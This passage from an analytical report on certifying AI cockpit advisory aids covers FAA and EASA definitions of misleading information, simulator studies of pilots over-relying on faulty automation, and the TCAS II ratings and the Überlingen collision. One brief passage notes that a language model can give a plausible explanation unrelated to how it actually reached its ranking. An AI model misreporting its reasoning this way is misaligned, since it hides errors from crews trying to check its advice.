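The definition of misleading information was contentious when industry and regulators drafted it. A working group of the Aviation Rulemaking Advisory Committee, which advises the FAA on new rules, prepared a revision of the display circular. According to the committee's *Meeting Minutes* (2006), the group discussed the term at length, and its co-chair, Clark Badie of Honeywell, and Steve Boyd of the FAA gave examples of how complex and controversial some of the issues had been. The minutes don't record the competing positions, but the attached letter and draft show some of the difficulties.

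One question was whether "misleading" meant more than "incorrect". The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a separate safety group, wanted displays to detect and remove misleading attitude, airspeed and altitude information. This contradicts the draft's definition, under which information stops being misleading once a monitor has detected the error and alerted the crew. The working group replied that it was reading "misleading" as "incorrect" in this case. It also pointed out that equipment cannot always identify which of two conflicting sources is wrong, so its draft called for a way to make the crew aware immediately when the captain's and first officer's displays disagree.

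Engine specialists wanted misleading indications on more than one engine to be extremely improbable, the standard for catastrophic conditions. The working group proposed the less demanding standard for hazardous conditions, arguing that displays had improved, that automatic controls now protected the engines, and that regulators had accepted the hazardous standard in recent certifications. The 2014 circular uses the stricter rating. It also allows a catastrophic rating for misleading crew procedures, which the 2006 draft had treated as no worse than major.

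The same specialists wanted the guidance to state that no single failure may cause misleading indications on more than one engine. The working group refused, because a design error can affect every part of a display system at once and no system could meet such a requirement. Similarly, if one AI model supplies the recommendation on both pilots' screens, the screens will agree even when the model is wrong, so the crew cannot detect the error by comparing them.

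The committee approved the draft as a recommendation, with one abstention and no votes against. The definition in the 2014 circular is almost identical to the draft's, so it still depends on whether the crew notice the error.

### Hazardously misleading information in terrain warnings

A terrain awareness and warning system compares the aircraft's position and flight path with a stored map of the ground and alerts the crew if they are in danger of hitting it. The FAA used the phrase "hazardously misleading information" for years in TSO-C151, its standard for this equipment. Revision c of the standard, *Terrain Awareness and Warning System (TAWS)* (2012), defines the phrase as a wrong picture of the danger the ground poses to the aircraft, shown while an alert is active.

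This definition covers only what the system shows during an alert, and it does not specify how large the error must be or how long it must last. It also leaves out errors in the data that the system receives. Revision b of the FAA's *Terrain Awareness and Warning System* (2002) did not require manufacturers to consider false altitude, terrain or airport data when they showed that they met the failure classifications. If a mountain was missing from the stored map, the display could be dangerously wrong without counting as hazardously misleading information.

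The exclusion is understandable in a standard for a warning computer, whose maker may have no control over the map data. The same exclusion would be a serious gap in a standard for AI aids, because a trained model gets its behaviour from data. A developer could blame bad training examples for a dangerous recommendation and exclude the failure from the classification.

In its terrain standard, the FAA rates an unannounced loss of function as severely as hazardously misleading information, and more severely than an announced loss. The crew may take the absence of a warning to mean that the ground ahead is clear, so a system that stops working without alerting them can mislead them.

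Revision d, the FAA's *Terrain Awareness and Warning Systems (TAWS)* (2017), drops the word "hazardously" and refers only to "misleading information". It gives no reason for the change, but one possible reason is that the word invited confusion with the "hazardous" severity category. When the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed its own version of revision b, the UK Civil Aviation Authority objected that hazardously misleading information must by definition be hazardous, yet the standard rated it only major. EASA rejected the objection in its *Comment Response Document (CRD) to Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 14-2005* (2007), saying that "hazardously" was part of a term specific to this standard and was not meant to match the vocabulary of safety assessment.

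The objection exposed a real problem with the term, but it probably doesn't fully explain why the FAA dropped the phrase, because the FAA kept it in 2012, five years after EASA's reply. A simpler explanation is that the FAA may have dropped the phrase because the definition was no longer in its own document. Revision c of the standard defined the phrase in its own technical appendix. Revision d has no such appendix and refers manufacturers to DO-367, an RTCA standard, for the detailed requirements.

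The wording could change again. According to *Terms of Reference Terrain Awareness Warning System (TAWS)* (RTCA, 2024), the FAA and EASA asked RTCA to reactivate the committee responsible for DO-367 to discuss several issues and update the standard or produce reports.

### Hazardously misleading information in satellite navigation

Satellite navigation has a more exact definition, built on four quantities:

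- The position error is the distance between the aircraft's true position and the one that the receiver calculates.
- The alert limit is the largest position error that is acceptable for the operation.
- The protection level is the receiver's own estimate of how large the error could be, set high enough that the true error should almost never exceed it.
- The time to alert is the longest delay allowed between the error becoming unacceptable and the equipment alerting the crew.

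The receiver can't measure its position error in flight, because it would need to know the true position. Instead, it compares the protection level with the alert limit and alerts the crew if the protection level is higher. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Considerations for Alerting* (2013) explains that an alert in this equipment means its positioning performance does not meet the integrity requirements. Integrity here means how far the crew can trust the position, including the equipment's ability to warn them when they should not use the position.

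Information is hazardously misleading when the position error exceeds the alert limit and the crew receive no alert within the time allowed. The International Civil Aviation Organization sets the limits for each type of approach. For APV-I, an approach with vertical and horizontal guidance from satellites, the vertical alert limit is 50 metres and the time to alert is 10 seconds. The probability of hazardously misleading information may be no more than 2 × 10⁻⁷ per approach, or one in five million. At an airport with 1,000 such approaches a day, that would allow about one case in 14 years.

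The table below applies the vertical limit to four hypothetical approaches.

| Protection level | True vertical error | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 12 m | The guidance is safe to use |
| 30 m | 38 m | The guidance is misleading, because the error exceeds the receiver's estimate, but it is within the alert limit |
| 30 m | 60 m | The guidance is hazardously misleading if the crew receive no alert within 10 seconds |
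| 58 m | 12 m | The receiver alerts the crew, who lose the guidance although the position is good |

In the third approach, the aircraft could be 60 metres lower than the crew believe. An airliner descending towards the runway at 140 knots and a typical angle of three degrees loses about 38 metres of height in 10 seconds, so the time limit matters as well as the distance limit. In the fourth approach, the crew lose good guidance because the receiver can't rule out a large error.

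This definition does not depend on the pilot. A 60-metre error with no alert is hazardously misleading even if the captain looks out of the window and notices that the aircraft is too low. Engineers can therefore test the equipment against the definition without predicting how crews will behave, which they cannot do with the definition of misleading information for displays.

### When the information is a recommendation

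These methods work well for quantities such as altitude and position, which have a true value. Some outputs of a decision aid are similar. For example, when the AI model on the F-35 identifies an aircraft, the identification is either right or wrong, even if nobody can check it at the time.

There is usually no single correct recommendation. Two experienced crews with the same correct information might choose different airports, and both choices could be safe, so engineers can't measure a recommendation's error and compare it with an alert limit.

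The definitions for displays and navigation can still be extended to recommendations. The following test is an analytical proposal, not a regulatory standard. A recommendation would be hazardously misleading if it met all four criteria:

1. It is materially wrong.
2. Neither the system nor the crew can be expected to detect the error in time.
3. The crew are likely to act on it.
4. Acting on it would cause harm.

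The first criterion needs a threshold that the developer sets before testing. For the airport adviser, a recommendation could be materially wrong if the airport failed a safety requirement, such as runway length, or if the aid passed over a much safer airport. The developer should judge the recommendation on information obtainable at the time, so a sensible recommendation does not become wrong because a vehicle later breaks down on the runway. If qualified crews with correct information disagreed about the best option, the aid would not be materially wrong to recommend any safe one.

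For the second criterion, a manufacturer should have to meet the FAA's conditions for crew credit before claiming that the crew would detect the error. The third could easily become a loophole, because a manufacturer could say that pilots make their own decisions and so are unlikely to act on the advice. It is safest to treat this criterion as met whenever the aid is meant to influence the decision. Doing nothing because the aid has reported no problem should also count as acting on its advice. The fourth criterion separates hazardous advice from advice that only wastes time or fuel, and the amount of harm then determines the severity category.

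A wrong ranking is hazardous only in some situations. Suppose a calculation error makes the aid rank airport A above airport B, when B is ten minutes closer. The mistake is an inconvenience if both airports are safe and the aircraft has plenty of fuel, but the extra ten minutes could be fatal during a cabin fire. The developer can't call a ranking error harmless without specifying the situation, just as the FAA assesses failure conditions for particular phases of flight.

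An omitted option is harder to classify. Suppose the aid lists three airports and describes them all correctly, but leaves out a fourth that is closer and has a longer runway. Everything on the screen is true, so the omission does not obviously fit the FAA's definition of incorrect information. But if the crew reasonably believe that the list contains every suitable airport, the list as a whole is wrong. The FAA's treatment of silent terrain-warning failures supports counting such an omission as misleading. The developer could make the omission easier to detect by showing which airports the aid rejected and why, although that would not reveal an airport missing from the database.

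False confidence is a further problem because a crew can't tell from one flight that a confidence figure is wrong. If an aid labels 100 recommendations as 95 per cent certain, about five should turn out to be wrong. If 30 are wrong, the label is badly misleading, but a crew who see only one of the 100 can't tell. The label may do no harm when the recommendation is good, but it makes the crew less likely to check a bad recommendation and more likely to act on it. It can also do harm directly if the crew use it to decide how much fuel to keep for diverting to another airport.

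Like a confidence percentage, the protection level in satellite navigation indicates how far to trust an output. Engineers can calculate the protection level because they have detailed models of the errors in satellite signals. Without comparable evidence about a trained model's errors, a confidence percentage on the screen does not give the crew the protection that a navigation receiver does.

A persuasive but false explanation can be dangerous even when the recommendation is right. Suppose an aid recommends the best airport but gives its dry runway as the reason, when the runway is wet. The crew may go to the right airport but allow too little distance for braking. The FHA should therefore treat the explanation as a separate output with its own failure conditions.

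If a recommendation is wrong, a false explanation can hide the error from a crew trying to check it. A language model can write a plausible reason that has nothing to do with how the aid ranked the airports. An explanation from the same system should therefore not count as an independent check, for the same reason that the FAA wants a separate processor to flag display errors.

Advice can also go out of date. Suppose that at 14:00 an aid correctly recommends an airport with clear weather. Fog closes the airport at 14:20, and by 14:30 the aircraft no longer has enough fuel to reach another airport. If the aid still shows the airport as suitable at 14:30, its advice has become misleading. The test for misleading information should therefore apply when the pilot uses the advice, not only when the aid gives it.

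The developer also needs an equivalent of the time to alert. In this example, the crew must receive the new information early enough to choose another airport before 14:30, so a warning at 14:35 would be accurate but too late to use. The FAA already recommends checks for stale sensor data when the displayed information is safety-critical. A timestamp beside the recommendation would help the crew judge its age, but it would not show that fog had formed.

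In a fighter, the permitted delay could be much shorter. A cue to fire may be correct when it appears and wrong a few seconds later because a friendly aircraft has crossed the line of fire. The pilot may fire at once, so the developer would have to show that the aid withdraws the cue before the pilot can act on it.

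## Reliance: how often pilots follow wrong advice

Since the 1990s, researchers have measured how often people act on an aid's misleading advice or miss what it fails to report, mostly in simulator experiments where the aid was deliberately made to err. Most of the pilots were civil pilots, and few experiments had more than ten people using each version of the aid. The results show that trained pilots cannot be relied on to catch bad advice, but the data are too coarse to give a dependable rate for how often pilots follow it.

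### Commission and omission

Reliance means acting on a system's output without an independent check good enough to catch an error. It isn't always a mistake, because a pilot who follows correct advice unchecked gets a good result and saves time. A pilot can also express doubts about an aid and still rely on it, because reliance is defined by behaviour.

*Automation Bias*, a 1998 study of airline pilots by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, attributes automation bias to the use of automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". It leads to errors of commission, in which people follow a wrong cue, for example by shutting down a healthy engine because of a false fire message. It also leads to errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the aid did not report it, for example by flying on towards a fogbound airport because no warning has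 appeared.

A related term, complacency, means watching an automated system too little because it seems to be working. Complacency explains errors of omission better than errors of commission, since a pilot can study a recommendation closely and still accept it when it is wrong.

An experiment with 80 students, described in Skitka's NASA report *Automation*, shows both errors. The students kept a symbol on a moving target while they watched gauges and a map. Half had an aid that announced events and told them how to respond. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The experimenters had told the students that the aid could make mistakes and that the gauges and map were always right.

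Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it did not announce, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six. The aid had therefore made them less watchful. They also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, although the gauges or map contradicted every one.

Yet the aid raised the students' overall score from about 84 correct responses in 100 to about 89, because it prevented more mistakes on ordinary events than it caused on the events it got wrong. Failure condition classification depends on how bad the new errors introduced by an aid could be, so a better average does not justify a low rating.

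### A false engine fire

Airline pilots made similar errors when Mosier and colleagues tested them in simulated flights with faulty automation. The displays were much like those of a Boeing 747-400. In the best-known event, described in Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), the crew alerting system falsely announced an engine fire. Virtually all the pilots shut down the engine, even though the experimenters had reminded them before the flight that five other indicators of an engine fire were available.

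This is a problem for anyone claiming crew credit, because the pilots had the means to detect the error and knew it. But a fire warning is unusual advice. Pilots train to act on it promptly, and obeying a false warning is usually safer than ignoring a true one because an airliner can fly with one engine shut down. A fighter pilot who receives a cue to shoot has no similarly safe choice, because ignoring a correct cue could get the pilot killed and obeying a false one could kill someone on the same side.

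The pilots may have followed the computer more out of self-doubt than out of trust in it. Aviation Today suggests that a pilot who has not been following events closely may feel out of date and assume that the computer has newer information. If so, telling pilots that an aid can be wrong would not be enough, because they would also need to understand the situation well enough to contradict it.

### Poor routes and wrong advice about ice

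Pilots have more time to think when planning a route than when responding to a fire warning. In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) asked 30 airline pilots to plan detours around bad weather, with ten using each of three versions of a computer aid. In the simplest version, pilots drew their own routes and the computer calculated the time and fuel. The second version also let them set limits on turbulence and rain and request the shortest route within those limits. The most automated version had all these tools and also proposed a route as soon as it detected a problem.

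On a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, the computer treated the weather forecast as certain and proposed a route between two severe thunderstorms that might merge. Four of the ten pilots who were automatically shown this proposal chose the route, as did three of the ten who could ask for a route and one of the ten who could only draw their own. Differences this small between groups of ten could be due to chance.

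Nine of the ten pilots who received the automatic proposal explored different kinds of route in detail, more than in either of the other groups. But several of them rejected a detour to the west because of moderate turbulence near the end, then went back to the computer's route without considering how uncertain the forecast was. Layton and colleagues therefore concluded that these pilots had not blindly accepted the advice. A manufacturer that saw its test pilots compare routes in this way might mistake the comparison for an independent check, even though the pilots had examined the alternative more strictly than the recommendation.

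Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*, tested displays that help pilots deal with ice on the aircraft. Ice can stall the wing or the tailplane, and the two stalls require opposite control movements, so confusing them is dangerous. Twenty-seven pilots flew simulated approaches in icing conditions. Nine had no aid, nine had a status display that showed the icing problem, and nine had a command display that showed them what to do. Both displays helped when their information was accurate. When it was wrong, pilots with a display performed worse than those without one, and the command display did more harm than the status display.

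Researchers from Delft University of Technology and the Politecnico di Milano found a similar difference in helicopter navigation. Friesen, Borst and colleagues (2022), in *Human-automation interaction for helicopter flight*, had eight helicopter pilots fly around areas of bad weather in a simulator. Each pilot used three displays:

- a basic map showing the helicopter, the targets and the weather
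- an advisory display that added a recommended route
- a constraint-based display that marked all the safe turning points the computer had found and the extra distance each would add, but left the choice to the pilot

The software behind the advisory and constraint-based displays could plan only routes with one turn. In one test, the shortest route ran through a gap between two areas of bad weather and needed two turns, so the software could not find it. All eight pilots found the gap with the basic map and seven did with the constraint-based display, but only two did with the advisory display.

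In another test, new bad weather appeared on the map, but the software ignored it and recommended a route straight through it. The pilots could see that the advice was wrong and did not follow it exactly, but four of the eight still went around the weather on the side the computer had suggested, which was the longer way. Six had chosen the shorter way with the basic map, and seven with the constraint-based display. Bad advice can therefore lead pilots to a worse decision even when they recognise that it is wrong.

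The harm in this experiment was mostly extra distance, which uses fuel. Friesen and colleagues analysed the fuel predictions of seven pilots. After the new weather appeared, three of the seven overestimated how far they could get when using the advisory display, and none did when using the basic map, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### Airport recommendations and a cockpit chatbot

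*Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) tested an aid similar to the airport adviser in the earlier examples, with 32 professional pilots from German airlines in an Airbus A320 simulation. The aid ranked airports with a hand-tuned formula instead of a trained model, but the formula had so many criteria that its rankings were hard to trace.

In the most revealing scenario, a power failure closed Hamburg airport about an hour before landing. The aid ranked Hanover first, which had good transport links to Hamburg but was filling up with other diverted flights. The aid had no data on traffic, and the experimenters had told the pilots that it used only the information shown in its table. They counted any pilot who chose Hanover without considering traffic as relying too much on the aid. Eight pilots used each version.

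| Version of the aid | What the pilots saw | Chose Hanover without considering traffic |
|---|---|---|
| No AI support | A table of airport data once the problem arose | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations | The same data with up to three recommended airports | 6 of 8 |
| Continuous hints | Airport data throughout the flight, with possible problems highlighted but no recommendation | 4 of 8 |
| Hints and recommendations | Highlights throughout the flight and recommendations once the problem arose | 3 of 8 |

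Only the difference between recommendations and no AI support was statistically significant. Six out of eight is an imprecise estimate, consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 35 to 97 per cent. Still, most of the pilots who received only a recommendation overlooked a consideration that nearly all the unaided pilots either took into account or did not need. These were experienced pilots making a familiar kind of decision with no time pressure.

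The aid's hints also influenced some pilots. When it highlighted slightly wet runways in red at Berlin, a good alternative, some pilots leaned towards Hanover even though they judged the Berlin runways to be fine. A display can therefore influence a decision without recommending anything, so a manufacturer should not assume that removing the recommendation eliminates the risk.

In another scenario, a passenger had a heart attack and 31 of the 32 pilots diverted to Casablanca, the aid's first choice. Nearly all the pilots without AI support also chose Casablanca, so agreement with the aid in this scenario is weak evidence of reliance. To measure reliance, an experiment has to include advice that is worse than what pilots would decide on their own.

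Language models add the problem of fluent answers to questions that a pilot asks during a flight. *A Pilot Study* (Arnold, Robertson and colleagues, 2025) reported an experiment in which 23 volunteer pilots, many of them private pilots, flew a simulated light aircraft from a mountain airport in conditions based on real fatal accidents. One group could question Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 language model that could look up aircraft manuals and other aviation material. Its maker has since replaced it. The other group had LISA, a purpose-built assistant that compared the flight with past accidents and gave short warnings without being asked.

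On the first flight, the engine produced too little power. Every pilot with the chatbot took off and crashed, while 80 per cent of those with LISA avoided the accident. On the second flight, the engine worked and the pilots had to choose the right runway and flap setting. Nine of the eleven pilots in the chatbot group no longer used it. The other two asked it about flaps and got an answer that was right for most training aircraft but wrong for this one, and both crashed.

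Arnold and colleagues present these as the first simulated fatal accidents in which a language model's invented answer played a part, but how much the chatbot contributed is uncertain. Seven of the eleven pilots in the group crashed on that flight, including five of the nine who ignored the chatbot. Many pilots already held the same wrong belief about the flaps. The chatbot confirmed it, which removed a reason for a pilot with doubts to open the manual.

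Studies of newer assistants have not yet shown how much pilots will rely on them. In *Principles for 'intelligent assistant' systems in future flight deck design*, Saunders, Blundell and colleagues (2026) had four professional pilots evaluate a system that carries out an engine shutdown checklist, announcing each action and leaving time for the pilot to stop it. The researchers studied what information pilots need, and they say its effect on reliance needs further study. The US Air Force trial of an iPad assistant with 24 test pilot students may provide military evidence, depending on whether the assistant gave wrong answers and how the students treated them.

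### What increases reliance

Whether pilots follow wrong advice seems to depend heavily on whether they see it before forming their own plan. Pilots who see a recommendation first tend to ask whether anything is wrong with it, while pilots who already have a plan can compare the two. In the Hamburg scenario, only two of the eight pilots in the recommendations group rejected Hanover because of traffic, and both had set the recommendations aside and weighed the options themselves. When Zhang and colleagues gave pilots hints during normal flight and recommendations only later, three of eight relied too much on the aid, compared with six of eight who had recommendations alone. The groups were too small to prove that the earlier hints made the difference.

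Pilots consider fewer alternatives under time pressure. In the heart attack scenario, many looked only at the first airport in the table and checked whether it was suitable. They considered more airports in the scenario where Hamburg was closed and there was no hurry. But six of eight still followed the bad recommendation there, so more time alone does not make a crew an effective check on the advice.

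The evidence on how workload affects reliance is not very clear. Skitka's students found the task equally hard with and without the aid, and the helicopter pilots reported no significant difference in workload between displays. High workload should increase reliance because a busy pilot has less attention to spare for checking, but it can also lead pilots to stop using an aid. Many of those who had the chatbot gave up on it after a few exchanges, and its long answers frustrated many of them.

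Losing the independent source of information is more serious, because even a suspicious pilot may have nothing to check against. The pilots who faced the false fire message still had their engine instruments. In the Hamburg scenario, the missing fact was not on the aid's screen, and pilots had to think of asking air traffic control. An aid that gathers weather, fuel and runway data into one table saves work, which 30 of the 32 pilots in that study named as a benefit. But pilots have less reason to look elsewhere as the aid replaces more of their separate sources.

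### A better aid and a weaker check

The experiments give some indirect support to the earlier point that crews may check an aid less as its record improves. In Skitka's table of correlations, students who thought the aid gave wrong instructions more often tended to make fewer errors of both kinds, but her text describes the opposite relationship. Students who felt they could hand responsibility to the aid made more errors.

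Pilots who check less are not necessarily careless. Suppose an aid gives dangerous advice once in 1,000 recommendations and a proper check takes two minutes. A pilot who checked every recommendation would spend about 33 hours for each error found. Most of that time would seem wasted, and a pilot with other urgent work might reasonably do that work instead.

Experience also would not teach pilots when to suspect the aid. The pilots in Zhang and colleagues' experiment had a median of 2,500 flight hours but had made a median of only 1.5 diversions. If the aid's error rate were one in 1,000, hardly any of them would see it fail at a real diversion in their career. They would know it could be wrong only because somebody had told them, as the experimenters told Skitka's students.

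The chatbot experiment offers limited evidence of this effect. Most pilots abandoned the chatbot after it failed to help them on one flight, so it could not mislead them on the next. Pilots with LISA had good reason to keep listening to it. However, the two assistants differed in many other ways. The experimenters also did not make LISA give wrong advice, so nobody knows whether its users would have caught a mistake. A direct test would give similar pilots the same aid at different levels of reliability, long enough for habits to form, and then introduce the same error in each group.

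Making an aid more reliable is still worthwhile. If a tenfold fall in dangerous advice led pilots to follow 90% of it instead of 50%, harmful outcomes would still fall more than fivefold. But almost all of the improvement would come from the software. A manufacturer could not claim both that the aid is unusually reliable and that pilots will catch its errors as often as they caught the errors of a less reliable aid.

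### Pilots who reject good advice

Some pilots rely on aids too little. One new pilot in the LISA group deliberately ignored LISA's advice and afterwards blamed it for not preventing the accidents. In interviews for the airport study, 11 of the 32 pilots rejected recommendations or found them unhelpful, while 17 found them helpful or wanted them added. *Building Trust by Supporting Situation Awareness* (Storath, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports an early study of two prototypes in which pilots wanted an aid's trustworthiness guaranteed beforehand, rather than having to work out how far to trust it during an emergency.

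Pilots also do worse when they reject good advice. In another of Layton and colleagues' flight-planning cases, four of the ten pilots who had to draw their own routes chose a southern detour, which used about 3 per cent more fuel and took about eight minutes longer than going north. Three pilots in that group had not looked at the wind map and so missed the headwinds. The computer's suggestions would have helped them.

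This evidence shows that pilots do not obey computers automatically, but it gives little support for crew credit. To act as a safeguard, a pilot has to reject bad advice and accept good advice. A pilot who distrusts all advice from the aid loses the aid's benefits, and may still accept a wrong answer that matches an existing belief, as some pilots did with the flaps.

### Training and display design

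Skitka tested three simple precautions in a second experiment with 144 students: working in pairs instead of alone, putting the word "Verify" beside each instruction, and training students that they must verify everything. None of them reduced errors of either kind. In the pairs, the partner also had arithmetic problems to solve, to imitate a co-pilot's other duties. Skitka reports that automation bias also persisted in a related study of two-person crews of pilots, so a second pilot may not catch what the first one misses.

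Training about automation bias itself worked better. Students who learned about the two kinds of error still followed 2.59 of six wrong instructions (43%) on average, compared with 3.84 (64%) after ordinary training. Their errors of omission did not decrease. A warning about bad advice gives people a reason to question a message they can see, but it doesn't remind them to look when no message appears.

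Changing what the aid shows may do more than telling pilots to be careful. In the icing experiment, describing the problem worked better than commanding a response. The constraint-based helicopter display also kept pilots involved in choosing a route. When the software missed new weather, pilots could still use that display's distance markings, whereas the advisory display gave them nothing usable if its route was wrong. But the constraint-based display was hard to learn, and some pilots complained about the work it required.

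Pilots nevertheless preferred the advisory display, even when its advice was plainly wrong. Friesen and colleagues suggest that convenience may have influenced the ratings, or that pilots did not realise how much worse their decisions had become. To show that pilots will catch an aid's mistakes, a manufacturer therefore has to give test pilots wrong advice and record what they do, rather than rely on their favourable comments.

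Several airline pilots in the Hamburg study proposed withholding the recommendation until the crew had made its own decision. One compared this to a captain not stating a preference first, so that the first officer will think independently. Earlier research reviewed by Zhang and colleagues found that such delays can reduce overreliance but make systems less pleasant to use. The lost time also limits their value in an emergency and rules them out for many combat decisions.

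### From the simulator to combat

*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, treats military operations as one of the settings where automation bias matters most. The civil experiments suggest that fighter pilots would also be susceptible to it. The airline pilots in the 1994 flight-planning study had an average of 1,800 hours in military aircraft, and the researchers found no apparent link between performance and the type or amount of flying experience. But those pilots were planning routes around storms, so the finding does not show how pilots would respond to a cue to fire.

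The rates measured in these experiments cannot be applied to everyday flying, because they depend on how often the experimenters made the aid fail and how easily pilots could detect the failure. The results may understate everyday reliance, since many participants knew in advance that the aid could be wrong. They may also overstate it, since pilots may check advice more thoroughly when the danger is real than they do in a simulator.

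Wrong advice should be harder to catch in combat, given the short time, shared sensors and lack of a second pilot described earlier. Unlike the thunderstorms that airline pilots face, an opponent can also cause the error on purpose, for example by imitating the signals of another aircraft.

Fighter pilots, however, train intensively for particular missions, and their procedures may require them to confirm a target's identity by separate means before firing. These measures could make them much better than the volunteers in a civil experiment at catching the aid's errors, provided that the separate means do not depend on the same data as the aid. To test this, researchers would have to give combat pilots a familiar and usually reliable aid, have it give plausible but wrong advice during a demanding mission, and count how many followed it.

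## Cockpit advisories already in service and how they are classified

For decades, airliners have carried computers that advise pilots, so regulators have already had to rate how serious wrong advice would be. Three examples help show whether regulators base these ratings on a function's name or on its effect. TCAS II tells crews how to avoid another aircraft, terrain warning systems alert them to high ground, and tablet applications calculate take-off thrust and speeds. All three normally leave the flying to the pilot, yet the ratings for undetected errors range from minor to hazardous.

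### How the FAA rates TCAS II

TCAS II, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft and uses the replies to predict whether one of them will come too close. The crew first receive a traffic advisory, 20 to 48 seconds before the closest approach, so that they can look for the other aircraft. If the danger remains, they receive a resolution advisory 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach, with a vertical manoeuvre to fly. For a climb, a synthetic voice calls "climb, climb" and a green arc on the vertical speed display marks the required rate, normally at least 1,500 feet per minute. If both aircraft carry TCAS II, the two units coordinate by data link so that, for example, one crew climbs while the other descends.

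The FAA's *Airworthiness Approval of Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance Systems (TCAS II)* (2017) describes the equipment as "a supplement to the pilot", who keeps the primary responsibility for avoiding collisions. The FAA distinguishes between the ways the advice can fail. An engineer who classified the equipment only by its nominal role might rate a wrong advisory as minor.

| Failure | Severity category | Limit per flight hour near airports | Limit per flight hour en route |
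|---|---|---|---|
| The system stops working and the crew are told | Minor | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ |
| Missing advisory: a threat is present, but the advisory comes late or not at all, and the crew do not know the system has failed | Hazardous | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Incorrect advisory: the manoeuvre brings the aircraft closer to the threat | Hazardous | 10⁻⁴ (hardware faults) | 10⁻⁵ (hardware faults) |

Software that could produce an incorrect or missing advisory must meet level B. The equipment standard, TSO-C119e, also classifies a failure to provide reliable collision avoidance as "hazardous/severe-major", an older name for hazardous.

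The probability limits are much looser than the usual 10⁻⁷ for a hazardous condition because, according to the FAA, air traffic control and the pilots' duty to look out for other aircraft partly make up for a TCAS failure. But Maggard (2023), in *Collision Avoidance Systems*, a presentation for the FAA, stresses that applicants cannot use these safeguards to lower the severity to minor or to no safety effect. Crew credit is therefore partial, since the failure may happen more often but the software still has to meet level B.

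The hardware limits may be even easier to meet than they look, because an advisory can be missing only when a threat is present. The FAA lets applicants assume that another aircraft could pose a threat once every 10 hours near airports and once every 200 hours en route. If the limit covers both the fault and the encounter, and the two are independent, the equipment could have a hidden fault in about one flight hour in 1,000 near airports (10⁻⁴ ÷ 1/10) and one in 500 en route (10⁻⁵ ÷ 1/200). On that reading, the hazardous rating puts little constraint on the hardware and mainly constrains the software. An AI aid's dangerous errors would also come mainly from its software and training data.

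Level B is easier to apply to TCAS II than it would be to a trained model. All manufacturers must implement the same avoidance logic, because coordination between two aircraft depends on it. The industry standard specifies that logic down to pseudocode. Manufacturers must also analyse how well their tests cover every instruction that can affect a resolution advisory. No comparable specification exists for choosing the best airport to divert to.

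### A missing advisory

The FAA clarified how to classify missing advisories because engineers were getting it wrong. In 2006 a Boeing 737 and an Embraer business jet collided over Brazil, and everyone on the Boeing died. The Embraer's transponder and collision avoidance system (TCAS) were not operating and its pilots had not noticed, so neither crew received an advisory.

Earlier versions of the circular gave guidance on incorrect advisories but not on missing ones. Some manufacturers and FAA certification engineers therefore treated a silent failure as a loss of function and rated it minor. The 2017 circular explains that a loss is minor only if the equipment alerts the crew to it. Maggard reported in 2023 that, despite this guidance, applicants and FAA offices were still rating silent failures as minor or even as having no safety effect.

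Manufacturers have also argued that a system's role should affect its classification. When EASA proposed a hazardous rating for its own TCAS II standard, Garmin, an avionics company, objected that severity depends on the aircraft and its other protections. In a comment that EASA published, Garmin said that a unit designed as a secondary system, for example, might not deserve the rating. Severity does depend on the installation, but a secondary unit would give the crew the same instruction. EASA kept the hazardous rating in the standard it adopted, *ETSO-C119c* (2009).

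Comparison with simpler traffic systems suggests that telling the pilot what to do raises the rating. TCAS I, which US rules require on many smaller passenger aircraft, shows nearby traffic and issues alerts but does not recommend a manoeuvre. EASA's *ETSO-C118a* (2018) rates hazardously misleading information from TCAS I as major. The FAA's draft *TSO-C212a* (2025), which covers radar that detects other aircraft, also rates wrong data as major. Aircraft size may explain part of the difference for TCAS I, but a pilot who sees a wrongly placed symbol still has to decide what to do, whereas a wrong resolution advisory tells the pilot how to manoeuvre.

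### Überlingen and the duty to comply

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 freighter and a Tupolev Tu-154M passenger jet were converging at the same altitude near Überlingen in southern Germany. According to the BFU, the German accident investigator, one controller in Zurich was covering several jobs and two workstations. He noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev crew to descend. Seconds later, TCAS issued an advisory to climb to the Tupolev crew and an advisory to descend to the Boeing crew. The Boeing crew followed the TCAS advisory, but the Tupolev crew kept following the controller's instruction. The two aircraft collided while descending, killing all 71 people on board.

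TCAS had worked as its designers intended, but it could protect the aircraft only if both crews followed its advisories. A crew that weighed an advisory against other information, as a good pilot might with most advice, could defeat that protection. A similar collision had nearly happened in Japan the year before. Fullbrook reports that a Boeing 747 crew continued a descent cleared by the controller despite a TCAS advisory to climb, while a DC-10 crew followed a TCAS advisory to descend. The aircraft passed within 10 metres of each other.

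Pilots did not all understand their duty the same way. After Überlingen, Russian officials said that their pilots were expected to consider both the controller and the onboard system before deciding, as DW reported. The BFU criticised the ambiguity of the international rules, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) did have guidance against manoeuvring in the opposite direction to an advisory, because this can reduce the separation between the aircraft, particularly when their TCAS units have coordinated the advice.

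The BFU recommended making compliance with resolution advisories compulsory, and ICAO tightened its procedures. Pilots must now follow an advisory immediately, even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. European operating rules came to include a similar duty, which SKYbrary's *ACAS Regulation and Procedures* reproduces. In the United States, pilots may depart from a controller's clearance to follow an advisory. Under FAA guidance quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, a crew that doesn't respond effectively takes on responsibility.

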